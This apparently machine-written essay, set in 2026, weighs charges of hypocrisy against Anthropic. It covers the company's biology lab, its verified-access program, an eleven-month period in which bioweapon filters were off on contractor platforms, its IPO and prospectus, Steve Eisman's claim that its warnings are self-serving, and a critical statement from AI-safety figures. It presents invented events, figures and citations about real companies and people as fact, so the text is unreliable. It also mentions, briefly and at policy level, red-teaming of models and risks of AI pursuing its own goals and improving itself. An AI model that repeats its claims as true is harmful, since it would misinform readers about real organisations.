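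Outside biologists still had good tools from Anthropic, though its own staff had better ones. Anthropic released the faster code for anyone to use. Adaptyv, the company that tested Claude's protein designs in its automated lab, found expert-level skill in the Claude models it examined, including Opus 4.8 as well as Mythos Preview.

### Who gets access

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professional biologists Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. In late August Anthropic said it was working with the US government to set up access to Mythos for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs (2026) describes the program as invite-only in September. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for a later model, invites life science researchers to apply.

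The program is for people in the life sciences whose organisations pass Anthropic's vetting. As an example of what vetting can involve, applicants to OpenAI's similar scheme must prove their identity and affiliation, have authority to apply for their organisation, and describe a research purpose that fits its mission. A student or a curious patient would struggle to meet such conditions. By default, Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

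It is unclear whether Anthropic's own staff work under the same limits, but indirect evidence suggests that some do not. The Mythos 5.2 page includes a protein design score for Claude Opus 5.5 "without safeguards", so somebody at the company can run models with the filters off. Safety testing requires this, because testers can't measure how a model might help a criminal while a filter is blocking its answers. The score doesn't show which settings the life sciences team uses for ordinary research.

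Different rules for staff would be hypocritical only if Anthropic had no good reason for them. It has one, because it knows its employees and their projects better than it knows an anonymous customer. But the same reason would apply to a biologist at a university hospital once someone had checked her identity. Until the verification program opened, Anthropic's scientists had an advantage over many outsiders who were no more dangerous.

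Anthropic acknowledged that gap in August and said it was committed to closing it, so the charge of a double standard was strongest in the summer and has weakened since. But Anthropic still has a conflict of interest, because it decides which biologists get its best models and, now that it has a lab, may be competing with some of them. A few months' head start can decide who gets credit for a discovery, as the Copenhagen team's complaint about the enzymes illustrates.

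### Eleven months without filters

A failure that came to light in August raises more doubt about Anthropic's internal controls than anything known about the lab does. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a section of the Risk Report that Anthropic had published the day before. Most of the news coverage had focused on a different section, about AI systems that pursue their own goals.

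Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where the company collects human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a software setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer received an alert when someone asked about weapons. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and Anthropic conceded that many vendors' checks were too weak to stop even the less capable attackers it plans for. It wrote that before April, such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. A job in red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into misbehaving,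 would have been enough to get access.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Those 62 are a small number out of 133 million exchanges, but Anthropic argues in its threat report that skilled actors make dangerous requests look like ordinary research, and a search for harmful content could miss those requests.

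The danger was limited because the models were weak. Anthropic says the ones it released in 2025 could not have given a sophisticated user much help. But the filters were mainly meant to stop novices, and a poorly screened workforce of 50,000 could easily have included a malicious novice.

This looks more like carelessness than hypocrisy, since Anthropic disclosed the failure itself and had not meant the setting for contractors. It still undermines the company's case for trusting its internal controls. In the threat report, Anthropic says safe access to advanced biology requires knowing who users are and keeping records of what they do. For eleven months it lacked adequate vetting and automatic alerts for people working on its own models, while its filters were running for paying customers. Nothing connects the failure to the lab, but the lab's safety also depends on internal controls that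 outsiders can't see.

### Is research by professionals an exception?

Anthropic's defenders can reply that it is not hypocritical to restrict public access to biological capabilities while running a lab, because the company's warnings were always meant to leave room for controlled research by professionals. This reading fits what Anthropic has said since at least 2025, and the threat report concludes that "trusted user programs" are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

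By Anthropic's own reasoning, however, professional status is not enough to show that research is safe. Its five cases all involved working scientists, and it says that the bird flu researcher had a credible institutional setting. It also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed that their work was basic or defensive. If sincere professionals can contribute to a weapons programme without knowing it, then the safety of Anthropic's lab depends less on its scientists' good intentions than on what they study and who checks them.

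The subject of Anthropic's experiments is reassuring, since enzymes from phages are much less dangerous than engineered influenza. Oversight is the weak point, because the public knows of no outsider who reviews the experiments, whereas pharmacists have inspectors. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful AI models for major national security risks. The same argument applies, with lower stakes, to a lab that uses those models. Anthropic could appoint a biosafety committee with outside members and publish its minutes, as universities with federal money must. It has also promised to admit outside evaluators, and could ask them to examine how the life sciences team uses Claude.

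## Do the IPO plans show that the warnings are self-serving?

The accusation that Anthropic warns of catastrophe to help its business would apply even if the company had never opened a lab. Eastman hinted at it by mentioning the IPO in her subheadline. Breitbart's Lucas Nolan supported it with an argument from the investor Steve Eisman.

### The share sale as planned and as it happened

The $2 trillion that Reuters mentioned in September was a possible value for the whole company, not the sum Anthropic hoped to raise. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026), Anthropic announced in June that it intended to go public, three months before Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. In *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (14 September 2026), Randall contrasted those calls with Anthropic's pursuit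 of a $2 trillion valuation. He also reported that Sam Altman thought an OpenAI stock market debut would be "ill-advised".

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible shareholders, on 26 October (Anthropic, *Anthropic files S-1 with the SEC for proposed initial public offering*, 2026). By the week of the sale, it had lowered its target. *Investors Should Beware Anthropic’s IPO* (Krudy, 2026) reports that it was seeking up to $64.4 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

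Anthropic raised more. On 19 November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever. At the end of the first day of trading, the market valued the company at about $1.76 trillion.

Two months of dread about AI did not raise Anthropic's target valuation, which fell by almost a third before the sale. But this is a poor test of whether dread sells shares. Krudy links the lower target to a slump across the whole sector, in which an index of chip makers lost 34 percent from its June peak. Nobody can say what Anthropic's shares would have sold for if its researchers had kept quiet.

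### What Anthropic told investors about danger

Warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of sincerity, because American law lets investors sue over false statements and important omissions, which gives companies good reason to list every danger they can think of. Even so, Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, thought Anthropic's list might be the wildest that any company had ever published before going public. The list fills about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages. In it, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. It also says that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic accident, and that misuse of AI in biology could do more harm than the cyberattacks seen so far.

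Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had nearly the opposite impression of the same document. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated aligning AI mostly as routine engineering, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". The two readings are compatible because Beatrice Nolan was comparing the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere.

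His comparison is the more useful one for judging Eastman's suggestion. If Anthropic frightened people to make its shares attractive, it had every opportunity to frighten prospective investors too. According to Mowshowitz, it tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could when addressing them. A defender of Eastman could reply that lawyers tone down any prospectus, and that Coxon's post had already reached far more people than would read one.

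### The lab in the sales pitch

Anthropic was less restrained about biology. It told investors that drug companies worldwide would bring in more than $2 trillion in 2026, and that its customers, partners and own researchers all use Claude to discover and develop drugs. pharmaphorum quotes the company as saying it has invested in its own expertise "to build the best tools for the industry", through steps such as buying Coefficient Bio and "building a molecular biology lab".

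In September Anthropic had said that the lab was for fundamental research. A lab can serve both scientific and commercial purposes, and researchers who do experiments themselves will probably build better tools for other researchers. But Anthropic talked to the public about curiosity and strange microbes and to investors about an industry with a lot of money to spend, so critics who suspected a commercial motive were at least partly right.

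Anthropic's pitch to investors also included the lab's first result. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude has discovered a molecular machine with possible uses in biotechnology, "perhaps for gene editing". This presumably means the ART enzymes, whose function nobody had established when Anthropic announced them. The statement is hedged, but an investor could easily overlook the hedges. Anthropic went on to predict cures for cancer, Alzheimer's disease and the major infectious diseases. The day after the shares began trading, CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* (2026) described curing diseases as the company's plan for growth and profit.

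### The slowdown in the sales pitch

The prospectus is more awkward for Anthropic on pacing. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic told investors that it would admit the outside evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. This matches Amodei's essay, in which only the first step was unconditional. A month later, the company went slightly further than either document by unilaterally delaying a training run.

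Mowshowitz also concluded that the business plan centers on "closing the loop", his shorthand for recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that companies should pursue such self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". A company that depends commercially on self-improvement can still intend to pursue it carefully, but will find it much harder to conclude that it should not be pursued at all. This conflict is more closely related to what Amodei fears than anything the life sciences team does.

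Anthropic admits, in a passage Turner quotes, that guarding against AI's harms conflicts to some extent with "the natural incentives of a for-profit company". It has responded with an unusual governance structure, which the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) summarises. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh shareholders' profits against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the directors. The seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

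New shareholders therefore can't simply vote for more speed and less caution. But the arrangement protects the judgement of the founders, whose fortunes also depend on the share price. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### Eisman's argument

Markus, who posted a longer version of Eisman's remarks on Substack, quotes him as calling the warnings "all nonsense". Some parts of Eisman's explanation are more convincing than others.

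He begins with demand, saying that "token maxing is over". AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of text, and for a while many customers used as many as they could. Anthropic's results show slower growth but no collapse. Mowshowitz says revenue grew 45 percent from the second quarter to the third, which he considers disappointing for this company. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The loss came from a $5 billion bill for short-term computing power, which a company losing customers would not usually buy.

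Eisman also says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are taking a large share of the market, and that Anthropic and OpenAI realise they have no "moats", or lasting advantages that keep competitors out. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analyst note from before the September warnings, accepts part of this. It says that a lead on benchmark tests lasts only 6 to 12 months and that open-weight models were narrowing the gap. But it says Anthropic does have a moat in Claude Code, which has 54 percent of the market for coding tools in large companies. Customers have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software, so replacing it is expensive. The note also warns that relying so much on one product is a risk.

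Eisman then accuses the companies of "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation", but he offers no evidence of their intent. The crisis began when an employee resigned and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, which would be a strange way for Anthropic to start a campaign on its own behalf. Its alignment chief then said publicly that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Executives may have seen an opportunity in the uproar once it had started, but Eisman accuses the companies of creating it deliberately.

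The last step in the argument is that Anthropic and OpenAI expect to shape the new rules so that only the two of them are left in the market. Anthropic was in a poor position to shape federal rules that September. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Department of War had labelled the company a national security risk. Elon Musk runs a competing AI developer that would presumably be shut out of any duopoly, yet he responded to Amodei's essay by posting that Amodei was right.

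*电影《大空头》原型：AI巨头制造“末日恐慌”其实另有图谋！* ("The man behind *The Big Short*: AI giants have another aim in creating doomsday panic"; Huang, 2026) reports a simpler challenge from Eisman. He said that if the situation is so dangerous, the companies should postpone their IPOs, and that he had heard nobody propose this. Altman's remark about OpenAI's listing suggests that Eisman had missed at least one such proposal, but his point has some force against Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it could have waited. Rijo reports that it had also promised to buy $895.4 billion worth of computing power. Its fundraising and this commitment are both harder to reconcile with a slower pace than its small wet lab is.

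Eisman has interests of his own. Huang notes that Eisman had recently reduced his investments in AI and had called OpenAI and Anthropic the industry's Achilles heel. Neither Eisman's interests nor Amodei's shares make their arguments wrong. Michael Burry, another investor known for betting against mortgages, had similarly argued that regulation helps established companies.

### Which rules would help Anthropic?

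The theory about moats is easier to test against particular rules than against regulation in general. Some rules Anthropic favours would hurt its competitors more than Anthropic itself. It has long supported limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, where many of the best open-weight models come from. A crackdown on illicit distillation would also protect Anthropic from imitators.

Rules about biological misuse could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Anthropic runs Claude on computers it controls, so it can filter requests, check who is asking and ban accounts. A developer can do none of this once people have downloaded its model, and users can often remove the model's built-in protections. If the law required every capable model to have working filters against biological weapons, Anthropic would have to improve a system it already runs, while some open-weight developers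 would have to stop releasing their best models. The danger might justify such a law, but the law would still be worth a lot of money to Anthropic.

Other rules would burden Anthropic itself. The California law that it endorsed places most of its duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so small competitors avoid them. Embedded evaluators would see Anthropic's secrets. Limits on recursive self-improvement would restrict what Mowshowitz takes to be the company's core plan, while it would still have to pay for all that computing power.

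A slowdown would also be a strange moat, because a leading company loses ground if it waits while others keep working. Amodei's plan would protect Anthropic's position only if the companies behind it had to slow down too, and he admits that agreements with authoritarian governments depend on being able to verify them. If Chinese developers carried on, Anthropic would be giving an advantage to the open-weight models that Eisman says it is trying to escape. The moat theory therefore explains Anthropic's position on chips and copying fairly well, but it is a poor explanation for the call for a slowdown.

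### The opposite complaint

Many people who worry about AI accuse Anthropic of worsening a danger it knows is real, an accusation Eisman would find absurd.

The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the MisAnthropic Statement, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the organisation's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the new statement's central complaint is that Anthropic warns that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, or that a few could use it to gain too much power, "yet races to build it first". The signatories also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support.

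The signatories include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They can't all believe Anthropic's warnings. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that they disagree about almost everything but are all wary of any company that has persuaded itself that "its own dominance is the greater good". He is describing self-deception, and a company can deceive itself in this way while being completely sincere about the risks.

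In its announcement, the center made three more specific charges. It said that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a central advantage while warning the public about it, which matches Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. It also said that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and that in February it had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules about the safeguards its models need, by dropping promises to pause even if nobody else did.

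The charge about the policy comes closer to hypocrisy than anything in the articles about the lab, because it concerns a standard that Anthropic had set for itself. A promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic gave this one up as its models were becoming dangerous enough for it to matter, although openly withdrawing a promise is different from breaking it. The charge about lobbying, if true, also counts against Eisman's argument. A company that wanted heavy regulation to protect it would have little reason to weaken that regulation, unless it was weakening only the parts that applied to itself.

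On the day of the IPO, about a hundred people stood in the rain outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). Coxon spoke at the protest. In New York, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was telling an audience at the Nasdaq about the company's "safety-first" culture.

Both scenes are in Beatrice Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a Fortune article about the company's break with former allies. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, but it has since grown to more than 5,000 people. Five sources, three of them former employees, said it had at times struggled to preserve its original culture. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".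 Adler's account is hearsay about an unnamed group, and he now runs an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies. Still, it shows how far opinion had moved among people who take the warnings seriously.

### What caution has cost

In October, Amodei replied to criticism from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has campaigned for AI safety laws with the advocacy group Encode. Amodei listed safety choices that had cost Anthropic commercially, conceded some mistakes, and defended the "race to the top". A spokesperson gave Beatrice Nolan the same defence in November, saying that Anthropic wants to make safety "something on which AI companies compete".

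Anthropic chose what to put on that list, but some of the harm to its business is a matter of public record. Its dispute with the Pentagon began when it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It lost federal customers and has been in court ever since. A district court largely took its side in August, and an appeals panel upheld the security designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could harm it significantly however the case ends. In biology, the broad filter on Fable 5 annoyed the scientists whom the life sciences team was trying to win over. Mowshowitz also lists Fable's rules on retaining customer data among the reasons for the company's difficult third quarter.

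These choices make it hard to believe that Anthropic's concern for safety is only talk. They are weaker evidence of whether it would accept a very large loss. The military dispute was about what customers may do with a model, and Anthropic could refuse every concession and still train its next model on schedule. A reputation for caution also helps it recruit researchers and reassure corporate customers, so Anthropic may recover part of the money.

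### How much should a motive count?

Even if Eisman were right about Anthropic's motives, the warnings could still be true. A roofer who says that a roof is about to leak would profit from the repair, but the roof may be about to leak anyway, so it makes sense to give the roofer's word less weight and inspect the roof.

An example with invented numbers shows how much less. A listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some technology is seriously dangerous, and then hears a warning about it. How much the warning should raise that estimate depends on how likely the speaker was to give it if the technology were dangerous, and how likely if it were not.

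| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance of warning if it isn't | Listener's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist with nothing to gain | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Company that profits from alarm | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Company that always warns | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The last column can be worked out by imagining 1,000 such technologies, 100 of them dangerous. The scientist warns about 80 of the dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so 80 of 170 warnings (47 percent) are correct. The company warns about 90 of the dangerous ones and 540 of the harmless ones, so 90 of 630 warnings (14 percent) are correct. The company is more likely than the scientist to warn about a real danger, but its warning is weaker evidence because it would probably have warned even if the technology were harmless.

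Even the company that always warns leaves the listener at 10 percent, where they started. Its warning is uninformative, so it gives the listener no reason to worry less. Eisman concludes from a motive for the warnings that they are "all nonsense", but a motive isn't enough to show that. He would need separate evidence that the danger is small. Burry at least offers some, by arguing that large language models are not the kind of general intelligence that the warnings assume.

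Nobody knows the real figure for Anthropic. Alarm may bring helpful regulation, but it also brings protesters, subpoenas and nervous customers, so the company has less motive to exaggerate than readers might infer from the invented 60 percent. The IPO also can't explain warnings that predate it. In 2016, when he worked at Google, Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems, and in 2023 he testified to the Senate about biological attacks. He had a company to promote by 2023, so the paper is better evidence of his sincerity, though it dealt with much milder dangers than extinction.

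Much of the case for worry would also remain without Anthropic's testimony. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Coxon gave up his job, although he may have kept shares. The security experts surveyed about biological weapons had no product to sell to the public.

A company selling shares would probably talk about curing cancer whether or not cures were close, and it is easier to see how that promise would raise the share price than how a warning of extinction would. Readers who distrust Anthropic because of the IPO therefore have more reason to doubt its claims about what its biology can achieve than its warnings.

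### Why the accusation is so appealing

Accusations of hypocrisy can spread without anyone working through the incentives, and 2017 experiments by Jillian Jordan and colleagues help explain why. In the first of five studies, 619 people read four short stories about misconduct, such as an athlete taking performance-enhancing drugs or a student cheating on a take-home chemistry exam. Someone in each story condemned the misconduct. The researchers varied whether that person was the character participants would later judge, and whether the story revealed how that character behaved.

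Participants trusted and liked the character more for condemning the misconduct, but only when they didn't know how the character behaved. They seem to have taken the condemnation as a sign of how the character behaved in private. In the second study, condemning a misdeed improved a character's reputation more than claiming not to commit it. But in the third, participants thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music after condemning the practice than of someone who did it and denied it.

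In the fourth study, participants judged people who admitted to doing what they condemned no more harshly than people who did the same thing without condemning it. In the fifth study, admitting to an unrelated fault didn't help.

The participants judged fictional people over familiar misdeeds, which is different from judging a company that makes predictions about its own products. Still, the results fit the two kinds of critic fairly well. Anthropic has always said that it builds the technology it warns about. Participants forgave that sort of admission, and people who know Anthropic has made it tend to argue with the company's strategy. The signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement object to the impression that Anthropic builds the technology safely. If they are right, that impression is the kind of false signal that participants punished, and Anthropic's admission that it builds AI would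 not make up for it.
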